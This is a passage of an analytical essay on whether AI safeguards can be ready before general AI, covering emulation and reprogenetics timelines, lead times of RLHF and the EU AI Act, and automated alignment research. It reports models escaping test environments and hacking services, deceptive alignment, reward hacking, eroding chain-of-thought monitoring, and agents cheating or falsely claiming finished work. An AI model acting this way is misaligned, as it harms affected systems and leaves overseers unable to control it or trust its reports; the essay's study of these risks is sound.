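Schons doubts that gains from AI multiply through dozens of dependent steps, which suggests a longer delay. If a programme would take twenty years without AI, and AI makes four-fifths of the work ten times faster but leaves the rest unchanged, the programme would still take 5.6 years. Even if AI did that four-fifths instantly, the rest would take four years. The memo's figure is lower because it assumes that superintelligence has solved every problem except the physical ones. Schons is considering AI that assists human laboratories, whose staff need years of practice. His view fits the first years of general AI better, and the memo's fits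 a later stage.

Others expect less difficulty. In a LessWrong debate about whether humans could upgrade themselves in time, one participant argued that advanced AI could quickly develop emulation, and that this would be a promising use of early general AI. The participant didn't say how quickly, and even a year would be quick compared with the decades that emulation might otherwise take. Both sides expect emulation to come after general AI, but they disagree about whether it would still be useful.

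Whether a brain emulation project finishes in time depends on how fast AI changes the world. If a superhuman AI researcher leads to superintelligence within months, even a one-year project will finish too late. Ord thinks the change may be slower. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate without work experience, who might need six months to twenty years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. A lag like this would give an emulation project more time, but it might also delay the project.

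The first emulation would add little labour in any case. The memo's central estimate is that each emulation would need computing power equal to 20,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip from 2022), cost about $40,000 an hour, and run at most five times as fast as a living person. A senior human expert costs about $200 an hour. If developers could not rely on their AI, checking its work on the emulation would also slow the project. Having a reliable AI would reduce their need for an emulated researcher.

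### The likely order of arrival

General AI would speed up reprogenetics less. It might solve the remaining problems with making eggs and sperm from stem cells, but the children would still need twenty years or more to grow up. If general AI arrived in 2028 and made selected embryos possible by 2030, the first births would come in 2031 and the first research contributions between 2051 and 2056. If it arrived in 2038 and the embryos were ready in 2039, the first contributions would come between 2060 and 2065, no earlier than in one of the hypothetical programmes without AI.

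The date of adult augmentation is harder to predict. AI could design better implants or drugs, but it might still take months or years to test whether they improved volunteers' thinking. If a single trial were enough, adult augmentation could arrive almost as soon after general AI as emulation could. It could also arrive before general AI if somebody found an effective method soon, but there is no trend from which to predict that.

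The next table combines these illustrations with the earlier dates. It allows one to two years for emulation after general AI, assuming that people pursue emulation at once and that AI has reached the level the memo describes.

| General AI arrives | Human emulation | First researchers from reprogenetics |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029–2030 | 2051–2056 |
| 2038 | 2039–2040 | 2056–2065 |
| 2050 | Late 2040s if Schons's optimistic date holds, otherwise 2051–2052 | 2056–2065 |

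The most likely order is therefore general AI, then human emulation, then a generation of augmented researchers. Emulation comes first only if general AI arrives as late as the panel's median and Schons's optimistic date for emulation also holds. That date is for a generic brain, not a copy of a trusted person. Reprogenetics comes before general AI only if general AI takes more than thirty years or somebody stops its development. The panel's median leaves a real chance of such a long delay, since half of its conditional probability lies after 2050.

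## How long a safety insight takes to become a safeguard

If general AI arrives before emulated or augmented researchers, people who are already working will have to develop most of the safeguards against it, and do so soon enough. The best evidence on how long this takes comes from the dated histories of particular ideas, which took between a few weeks and about ten years to become safeguards.

A safety insight can pass through six stages before it becomes a safeguard. Somebody notices a danger, states it precisely enough for others to work on, and demonstrates it in a real system. Then somebody finds a remedy, tests it, and persuades developers or governments to adopt it. The time still needed depends on which stage the insight belongs to. Someone who first suspects that an AI might hide its aims has nearly all of this work ahead, while someone who invents a promising detector has only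 testing and adoption left. The order can also vary, since a remedy sometimes exists before anyone notices the danger it addresses.

### Learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, somebody has to write a rule for when to reward the AI. Nobody knows how to write a good rule for a task such as cleaning a table, and an AI may satisfy a crude one without doing what people wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge the behaviour instead. They showed a person two video clips of the AI, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a reward model, a second network that scores behaviour by how much people would like it. If the model gives the two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, then

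chance that a person prefers clip 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

A lead of one point, for example, means a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made, and the AI then learns to earn high scores. With 15 minutes to five hours of human feedback, the AI learned most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks in the experiment, and it learned to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback.

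OpenAI later applied the method to language models. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), in January 2021 it added an early version to its API, the service through which other developers use its models. Models trained this way became the default a year later. OpenAI described this as the first use of its alignment research in its product. General use came four years and seven months after the 2017 demonstration.

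Other start and end dates are just as defensible. Christiano and colleagues credit the basic approach to work published in 2012, which dealt only with small, simple problems. Counting from that work gives ten years, while counting from 2017 to the trial version gives three years and seven months.

Adoption was probably easy because the safeguard also improved the product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected people's comparisons of its models' answers and used them to adjust GPT-3, its main language model at the time. People preferred the answers of an adjusted model to those of an unadjusted one more than a hundred times its size. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing and data used for the original. A safeguard that made the model slower or less capable would have been harder to justify. OpenAI acknowledged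 that the adjusted models were far from fully safe and that their greater obedience might make them easier to misuse.

### Deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described a danger before any system had shown it. Training selects an AI for its results, so it can produce one whose aim differs from what its trainers intended. For example, an AI trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. In deceptive alignment, the system has learned what its trainers want and does it only as a means to an aim of its own, so its good behaviour in training is no evidence that it will behave well later.

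Researchers reported this kind of behaviour in a deployed model in December 2024, five and a half years after the definition. In 2025, other researchers countered it with experimental training. About six years passed between the precise statement of the idea and the testing of a remedy.

Christiano and colleagues could try their method immediately because the games and simulated robots already existed, but Hubinger and colleagues had no such test bed. An AI has to represent its trainers' aims before it can pretend to share them, so part of the delay was spent waiting for more capable systems. The 2019 paper could not have shortened that wait, but it gave researchers a definition to test those systems against once they existed.

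### The EU AI Act

A legal safeguard needs the agreement of many people who have no part in building the technology. *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2024) traces the negotiations over the European Union's main AI law. The European Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states, settled its position in December 2022, the Parliament settled its own in June 2023, and the two reached a political agreement in December 2023.

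The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the remaining dates. The law entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply a year later. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The whole process took five years and three months, half of it after the political agreement.

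WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the Commission can now demand documents, examine models, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. How much protection these powers give depends on whether the Commission uses them.

For general-purpose models, it may be better to start counting in the spring of 2023 than in 2021. Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation* describes how new AI systems prompted the Parliament's negotiators to take up the subject that spring. Counting from April 2023 gives three years and three months. Some members wanted a separate law, but adding the rules to a bill already under negotiation probably saved time.

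The lead time can also grow after rules have been agreed. An amending law has delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The later date is more than seven years after the original proposal.

### Controls adopted within weeks

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and on 18 August it described its new rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The rules require stronger isolation for risky work and wider monitoring, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying.

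OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had also built a new test based on the incident. The test gives a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra, a newer model, never did.

Anthropic's models had also entered real computer systems without permission, and the company took about a month to add controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new practices for outside testers and a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment.

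Both companies moved fast because they mostly extended safeguards they already had. OpenAI had monitored its riskiest work but not every run in which a model used tools. Anthropic had monitored some dangerous evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Neither company needed anyone's permission to change its own systems, and after the incidents nobody had to be persuaded that the danger was real. Both also accepted the extra computing that monitoring requires, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the computing used by the work being monitored.

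The companies were slower to notice the problem. OpenAI did not learn of the hack until a week after it happened, according to a September report in Fortune (2026). Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It then put the main controls in place in less than six weeks, about half the time the incident had gone unnoticed.

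The controls contain bad behaviour but don't remove its causes. One suspected cause is reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well in training without doing the task. Anthropic tested this by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model attacked systems outside its task and behaved worse than any of Anthropic's publicly available models that took the same tests. This is good evidence that reward hacking can cause such behaviour, but not that it caused the incidents.

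Anthropic had been working on reward hacking for months. In February it discarded three days of training after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Some flawed environments still got through, and its pre-release audits did not reveal how serious the misalignment was. In a later assessment, Anthropic called this work "unsettled science".

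A developer can also adopt a safeguard without applying it everywhere. Anthropic introduced filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left them off for a large body of conversations with contractors until April 2026. A lead time measured only to May 2025 would be eleven months too short for those conversations.

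### Insights that come too early

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street in September 1933. He realised that if an element released more than one neutron for each one it absorbed, the process could sustain itself and might power a bomb. He wrongly suspected that beryllium was such an element. According to the US Department of Energy's short biography *Leo Szilard*, he was little known among nuclear physicists and found little support. The historian Spencer Weart writes that Szilard alone concentrated on the problem for more than five years.

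Szilard applied for a patent in June 1934 and later had it kept secret. The War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936. It was not published until 1949, according to the blog Nuclear Secrecy. By 1938 Szilard had experimented without finding a suitable element. In his account in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls giving up the idea and writing to the Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent.

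That December, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium atoms can split. In March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn confirmed that the process releases about two neutrons for each one absorbed. Szilard had taken five and a half years to get from the idea to a demonstration because the physics he needed had not yet been discovered. Events then moved quickly. He persuaded many colleagues to keep sensitive results secret, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper. In October the US president received a warning letter signed by Albert Einstein and set up a committee on uranium.

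The deadline for secrecy was therefore the publication of that paper, six years before the first bomb. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by the researcher Katja Grace, the paper's publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German programme, which was already far behind for other reasons. The committee on uranium doesn't appear to be why the American programme later sped up. Szilard's prediction was excellent, but it is hard to point to a safeguard that made much difference.

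When an idea arrives before anyone can test it, the wait for something to test it on becomes part of its lead time:

earliest safeguard = later of (insight, first testable system) + time for the remaining stages.

Suppose a dangerous behaviour can first be tested in 2030 and the remaining stages take four years. The safeguard arrives in 2034 whether someone had the idea in 2019 or 2029. If the deadline is 2033, the safeguard comes too late even if the idea dates from 2019, unless having the idea earlier shortens the work after 2030.

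An early insight might help by preparing people for when tests become possible. Szilard was running the right experiment within about three months of the discovery of fission. But Enrico Fermi's group in the same building and Joliot-Curie's in France got the same result that month, apparently without years of thinking about bombs. Szilard's early start mattered more for policy, because he had already considered what publishing might lead to.

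*Examples of early action on risks* (2016), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for past efforts that resemble work on AI risk. It sought cases where people acted on an unfamiliar danger at least fifteen years ahead, with little feedback, when few leading scientists were worried about it. Leo Szilard's patent on the nuclear chain reaction fits reasonably well, although it came only eleven years before the bomb. H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel, before the neutron was discovered, but a novel doesn't count as a safeguard. AI Impacts found few examples and could not yet tell whether people rarely make such efforts or usually fail when they do.

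### Problems that are still open

Hand-picked cases are likely to be ideas that became known because something came of them, so the next table adds two unfinished problems. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues mentioned that an AI could exploit weaknesses in a learned reward, a form of reward hacking. In 2022, OpenAI called reliable refusal of harmful instructions an important open problem. In a test four years later, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but about one attempt in twelve still succeeded.

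| Case | Counted from | Counted to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new controls | Incident, July 2026 | Published rules, August 2026 | Under seven weeks |
| Anthropic's new controls | First incident, April 2026 | Controls described, August 2026 | Four to five months |
| Human feedback | Demonstration, June 2017 | Default in the API, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
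| Szilard's warning | Idea, September 1933 | Committee on uranium, October 1939 | 6 years 1 month |
| Deceptive alignment | Definition, June 2019 | Experimental remedy, 2025 | About 6 years, unfinished |
| Reliable refusal | Named as open problem, January 2022 | Still unreliable, September 2026 | 4 years 8 months, unfinished |
| Reward hacking | Mentioned in paper, June 2017 | Still unsolved, August 2026 | 9 years 2 months, unfinished |

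Averaging only the solved problems would underestimate how long problems last, because the slowest ones are still open. The Kaplan–Meier estimator corrects for this by including each open problem for as long as anyone has observed it. Suppose researchers follow ten problems and solve two of them after 20 years, leaving 80% open. Four of the other eight are only 30 years old, so they count only up to year 30. If one of the four older problems is solved after 60 years, the estimated share still open is 80% × ¾, or 60%. The three solved problems average 33 years, but most problems probably last more than 60.

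AI Impacts applied this method to famous mathematical conjectures, statements that mathematicians believe but have not proved. As described by Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. The results fitted a half-life of 117 years:

share still open after t years = 2^(−t/117).

For a curve of this shape, the hazard rate (the chance that an event happens in the next year if it has not happened yet) is constant. Here it is about 0.6%, so an unsolved conjecture has about a 6% chance of being solved within the next ten years, however long it has been open.

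Safety problems are unlikely to follow this rate closely. The list favours hard conjectures because easy ones seldom become famous, and this lengthens the estimated half-life. Old conjectures may also be easier to remember if someone solved them, which would shorten the estimate. AI is also changing the rate. Scientific American reports at least two original proofs of open problems that a language model produced with little human input, and many cases in which models helped mathematicians search the literature. Unlike a mathematical proof, a safety remedy still needs testing and adoption after someone finds it.

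The conjectures are most relevant to safety proposals that depend on a theoretical breakthrough, such as a proof that an AI's aims will stay the same as it becomes more capable. Finding such a remedy could take longer than all the other steps combined. Lead time may be no obstacle when a company can apply a known remedy to its own systems. The argument's third premise is right that an insight needs some lead time before it protects anyone, but the length depends heavily on what remains to be done. The quick cases show that weeks can be enough, though not how often they will be enough for the safeguards needed for general AI.

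### Safeguards that expire

A safeguard that works on today's AI systems may fail on later ones. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper whose co-authors included several OpenAI researchers called this method valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this monitoring had become less reliable with Astra.

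The finding came within weeks after OpenAI's new rules made such monitoring compulsory for more of its work. Under those rules, the monitors examine a model's actions and internal activity as well as its written reasoning. Using several types of safeguard makes it less likely that they will all fail together. But isolation can also stop working as models become more capable. In the July incident, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, and more capable models will be better at finding such flaws.

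A safeguard has to be ready by the deadline and keep working for as long as the danger lasts. If each safeguard takes four years to develop and lasts two, researchers must have the idea for its replacement two years before the original comes into use. That may be impossible if they can test the replacement only on the newer systems that defeat the original. Those systems would then go without a working safeguard for up to four years, unless developers delay them or find a faster remedy.

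## Whether safety research can be hurried and what to start early

Developers could avoid such gaps if researchers produced new safeguards as fast as new AI systems defeated the old ones. The argument's fourth premise is that nobody can speed up safety research that much. How far that is true depends on how many of the research steps must happen in a fixed order, and on whether AI can speed up those steps as well as supply more workers.

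### Serial and parallel work

Adding people speeds up parallel work but not serial work, whose steps must follow one another. Soares's *A note about differential technological development* (2022) shows why this matters with a hypothetical example in which aligning a general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years are four lines of work that take 25 years each, however many people join.

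In Soares's example, the four serial lines of research make up only a tenth of the labour, but each takes 25 years. If general AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish them. Anyone who brings it two years closer leaves them a year short, even if the same effort completes all 900 years of parallel research. Soares was answering researchers who justified making AI more capable on the grounds that their work advanced alignment even more.

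Suppose that a programme would take T years with its present staff, and that a share s of that time goes on serial steps. With N times as many staff,

time = T × (s + (1 − s)/N).

As N grows, the parallel part shrinks towards zero and the serial part stays the same, so added labour can speed up the programme by a factor of at most 1/s. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program. The table applies it to a ten-year programme that is 40% serial.

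| Staff | Serial part | Parallel part | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present number | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Twice as many | 4 years | 3 years | 7 years | 1.4 |
| Six times as many | 4 years | 1 year | 5 years | 2 |
| Sixty times as many | 4 years | 0.1 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 4 years | 0 | 4 years | 2.5 |

Doubling the staff saves three years, but going from six times the original staff to sixty times saves less than one. If the deadline is three years away, no amount of hiring will finish the work in time. The formula also underestimates the time needed, because it assumes that people can divide the parallel part perfectly and lose no time coordinating.

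### Does alignment wait for rare ideas?

Soares believes that serial work is what holds alignment back. Studying how today's AI systems behave is fairly parallel, since many people can make observations at once, but working out the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is not. He compares this conceptual work to Einstein's development of general relativity, or to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks needed somebody to withdraw for years and rethink the subject. He also believes that fields often form around slightly wrong concepts, which last until a new generation learns enough to see the problem and is young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however large the field becomes.

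Hiring brilliant people might not help much either, because researchers who can open a new direction tend to do that instead of speeding up someone else's. Separate efforts do make it more likely that one of them is right. With twenty independent lines of research, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. But if every line took twenty years, getting the answer would still take twenty years.

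One reader objected that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas many people working together can speed up engineering a lot, as they do in wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. Once somebody supplies a framework, many engineers could help apply it.

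The method of learning from human feedback went from a laboratory demonstration to a product in under five years without a new theory of minds, which supports the objector's view. But it did not make the models fully safe, so a complete solution may still need such a theory.

A third reader suggested that developers might not need theory if they had a "craft" of alignment, a set of techniques that work on AI up to a certain level without anyone fully understanding why. They could use each aligned system to help align a slightly more capable one before building it. This would work only if developers waited whenever the craft fell behind and the AI could do good safety research.

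### AI as a safety researcher

Early evidence on the second requirement comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic. They chose ten faults that researchers already know how to measure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source doesn't support
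- concealing uncertainty
- power seeking
- reward hacking
- social bias
- violations of privacy
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise
- obedience to instructions hidden in the material an AI is reading

For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then shared the result with the other four agents and began again, for up to 48 hours. On each test, the score was

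share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and they were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

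In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also helped on a test the agents did not know about and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

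Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault and kept the best, while the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours to beat the human ideas.

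On deception, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals.

The agents succeeded by searching quickly and seldom by having new ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods relied on one published technique, which they refined over many attempts. Giving an agent a human idea to start from made no clear difference in 30 further runs by Chen and colleagues. For faults that people can already measure, quick and cheap tests seem to matter more than rare insight. This is evidence against applying Soares's view to all safety work. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but its later title describes the result more accurately.

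Chen and colleagues also tested the step that the "craft" approach depends on, using a weaker AI to align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but the two models were almost equally capable, and the test covered only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to fix. Nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

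### Questions with no score to raise

Much research has no automatic score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on two research questions of this kind, taken from other researchers' unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how a language model's personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when an AI that works with tables is facing data unlike what it has seen before. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days for each question, along with full internet access, computing for experiments and $3,000 for AI use. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

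The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The graders gave these papers scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

The agents started with hypotheses much like those the original researchers first considered. They dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these systems identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

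More time or money probably would not have fixed these papers, since both agents finished with over half of their AI budget unspent. The agents lacked the judgement to tell a promising idea from a dead end. This failure fits Soares's account better than the study of measurable faults does.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given one of the questions, it failed in nearly all the same ways, so the problem was not limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

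Before the experiment, the researchers asked their collaborators for predictions, and nine of the eleven who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors they could not fix. That prediction was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that AI will continue to lack judgement for long.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Even AI systems that are capable researchers could make safety work faster without making it trustworthy. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper for the UK's AI Security Institute. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Deciding whether a hundred experiments together show that a new AI is safe to release is a fuzzy task, and people's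 judgement on such questions can be wrong in systematic ways.

Evidence is hard to combine when it shares a weakness. Suppose each of three tests fails to detect a dangerous AI 10% of the time. All three will miss it in one case in a thousand if the failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they have the same cause, such as the AI recognising when it is being tested. AI researchers that are copies of one model may share blind spots in the same way.

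Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones. Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones reviewers overlook. Some will also be unlike any a person would make. Today's systems already misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly an agent resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

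In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments eventually led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, people could discover that a safety assessment was mistaken by releasing a dangerous AI. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI has to learn to do the fuzzy tasks reliably before anyone depends on it for them.

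This is an argument about future systems, not an experimental finding, and many of today's errors are still fairly easy to catch. But if the argument is right, AI labour will shorten some stages of the lead time much more than others. Finding a remedy may take days, while confirming that it works on a more capable AI takes as long as before.

### Can AI speed up serial steps?

The 1/s limit applies to added labour, but AI can also make each step faster. How much this helps depends on why the step is slow.

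Some steps are slow because somebody has to think. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study built each attempt on earlier ones, but this partly serial search still took only hours. Wiblin's interview with Ord suggests that such gains in speed are limited while people remain the source of new ideas, because a researcher who hands a four-hour task to an AI misses the understanding that doing it would have brought. Ord also points out that nothing speeds up the mental work done during sleep and breaks, which he thinks lies behind many scientific breakthroughs.

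Other steps are slow because the experiments themselves take time. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious faults may show up only after an AI has worked on its own for days. In their study, five agents shared 150 attempts, or about 30 rounds. At half an hour per round, training took 15 hours. If each round needed a five-day test, the same search would take 150 days. Running more tests in parallel would help only if the agents could choose many good tests without waiting for earlier results.

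Better tools can sometimes turn serial work into parallel work. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers must test improvements one at a time on the production line. With an accurate simulator, they could test many at once. The essay argues that the availability of such tools limits how much labour a project can use at once. Chen and colleagues saw a small instance of this. When they stopped the five agents from reading one another's results, the share of the sycophancy gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each figure comes from a single run.

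Steps that require people to agree may be the hardest to hurry. Ord tells Wiblin that the United States and the Soviet Union proved to each other that they were scrapping bombers by sawing the planes in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. He thinks that people find such a solution only after working on a problem for a long time, and in this case both governments first had to accept destroying weapons they had already built. An AI might have suggested this method immediately without getting the governments to accept that any sooner.

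Suppose that three of the four serial years in the ten-year programme above are spent thinking and one is spent waiting for tests. If AI thinks ten times as fast as people and supplies enough labour to make the time taken by the parallel part negligible, the programme takes 1.3 years. If three of the serial years are spent waiting and one thinking, it takes 3.1 years.

The same AI will also speed up capabilities research, which brings the deadline closer. If general AI would have taken ten years and progress becomes four times as fast, it arrives in two and a half years. The first version of the programme finishes before then, but the second does not. Chen and colleagues expect feedback to be easier to get on capabilities than on alignment, so AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research. Premise 4 is therefore weakest for problems with quick, reliable tests and strongest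 for those that need a new theory, long experiments or political agreement.

### Decisions that cannot wait for AI

If AI will soon do some safety research more efficiently than people can, it might be best to leave that research until then. An experienced researcher who spends eight hours designing a new way to reduce sycophancy may be doing what AI agents will do overnight for less money. Building a test for a danger that nobody can yet measure is a better use of the time, because without a test the agents have no score to improve.

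But the research organisation Forethought argues that people will have to make some decisions before any AI is trustworthy enough to help. One is whether to trust the first automated researchers. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe, so an undetected fault in the first could spoil all later assessments. People have to judge that first system largely without AI help, or with help from a system they have no good reason to trust.

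Decisions about who may control very capable AI, and about how much evidence a developer needs before building a successor, could also come early. If a government waits until AI can give reliable advice, companies or other governments may already have made these decisions. People therefore need to prepare for them now, even if a later AI could have done the preparation better.

### Early and late work

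In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered how the value of work on existential risks (those that could permanently destroy humanity's prospects) depends on when a person does it. He expected this work to continue for decades.

Ord's main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that a different problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done too early could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

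Other kinds of work lose value if people postpone them. The first is course setting, or checking whether an effort is going in the right direction. An early correction saves more wasted work than a late one. The second is self-improvement, such as training or making an organisation run better. Its benefits last for all the years that follow. The third is growth, or bringing people into a field. Ord suggested that an hour spent on this early could lead to a hundred hours of work later, but warned that growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

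Serial depth is another reason to begin early, though it is the one Ord was least certain of. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. The ten-year programme shows how serial depth conflicts with nearsightedness, which favours waiting. To meet a deadline of 2038, the present staff would have to begin by 2028. Twice the staff could wait until 2031, and unlimited labour until 2034, after which adding workers would not be enough. Waiting would give a clearer view of the problem but make the programme depend on finding many more workers, human or artificial.

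Surveys in 2014 gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. Ord therefore recommended spending the next ten years mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most direct research for later. He allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk was real or to make a field respectable. Those ten years ended in 2024. His reasoning now supports more direct research than it did then, because the danger is closer and easier to see, and researchers can test their ideas on real systems.

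### Planning for an unknown deadline

The 2014 essay assumed a fairly distant deadline. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord asks what to do when the deadline is very uncertain. He gives a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a hundred. He rejects two common responses, picking the most convenient date and waiting until the date becomes clear. He argues that by the time the date is clear, only crude measures will be possible.

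His example of a long project is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and influence anyone. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if the deadline were certain to be later. If a project that finishes late is worth nothing, then to match one that pays off at once it must be better by a factor of

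1 / (chance of finishing before the deadline).

The table applies this to his forecast.

| Project | Time until it pays off | Chance of being in time | How many times as good it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A book | 5 years | 80% | 1.25 |
| A project that pays off at his median date, 2038 | 12 years | 50% | 2 |
| Reprogenetics, until the children do research | 30 years | 10–50% | 2–10 |

Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times as good as their second best, so a five-year or even a twelve-year project can still be the right choice. He says people who expect AI soon tend to undervalue projects such as founding a research field or an organisation, training students, building a movement and doing foundational research. Reprogenetics has to meet a much higher standard, but his forecast does not rule it out.

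Ord's advice is mainly for the AI risk community as a whole, whose efforts he compares to a portfolio of investments. Some people should prepare for an early deadline, when the world will be least ready, while others take on work that takes longer to produce results. Long projects should also depend less on present conditions, because by 2035 the leading companies, the governments in power and the technology itself may all be different.

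### Where effort counts most

Several people have objected that chances are only half of the calculation. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the other half "leverage", which is the impact a given effort would have if a particular timeline turned out to be true. The value of aiming at a timeline is then

value = chance of that timeline × leverage.

If there is a one-in-five chance that the deadline comes within five years, work aimed at that case needs four times the leverage of work aimed at a later deadline to be equally valuable.

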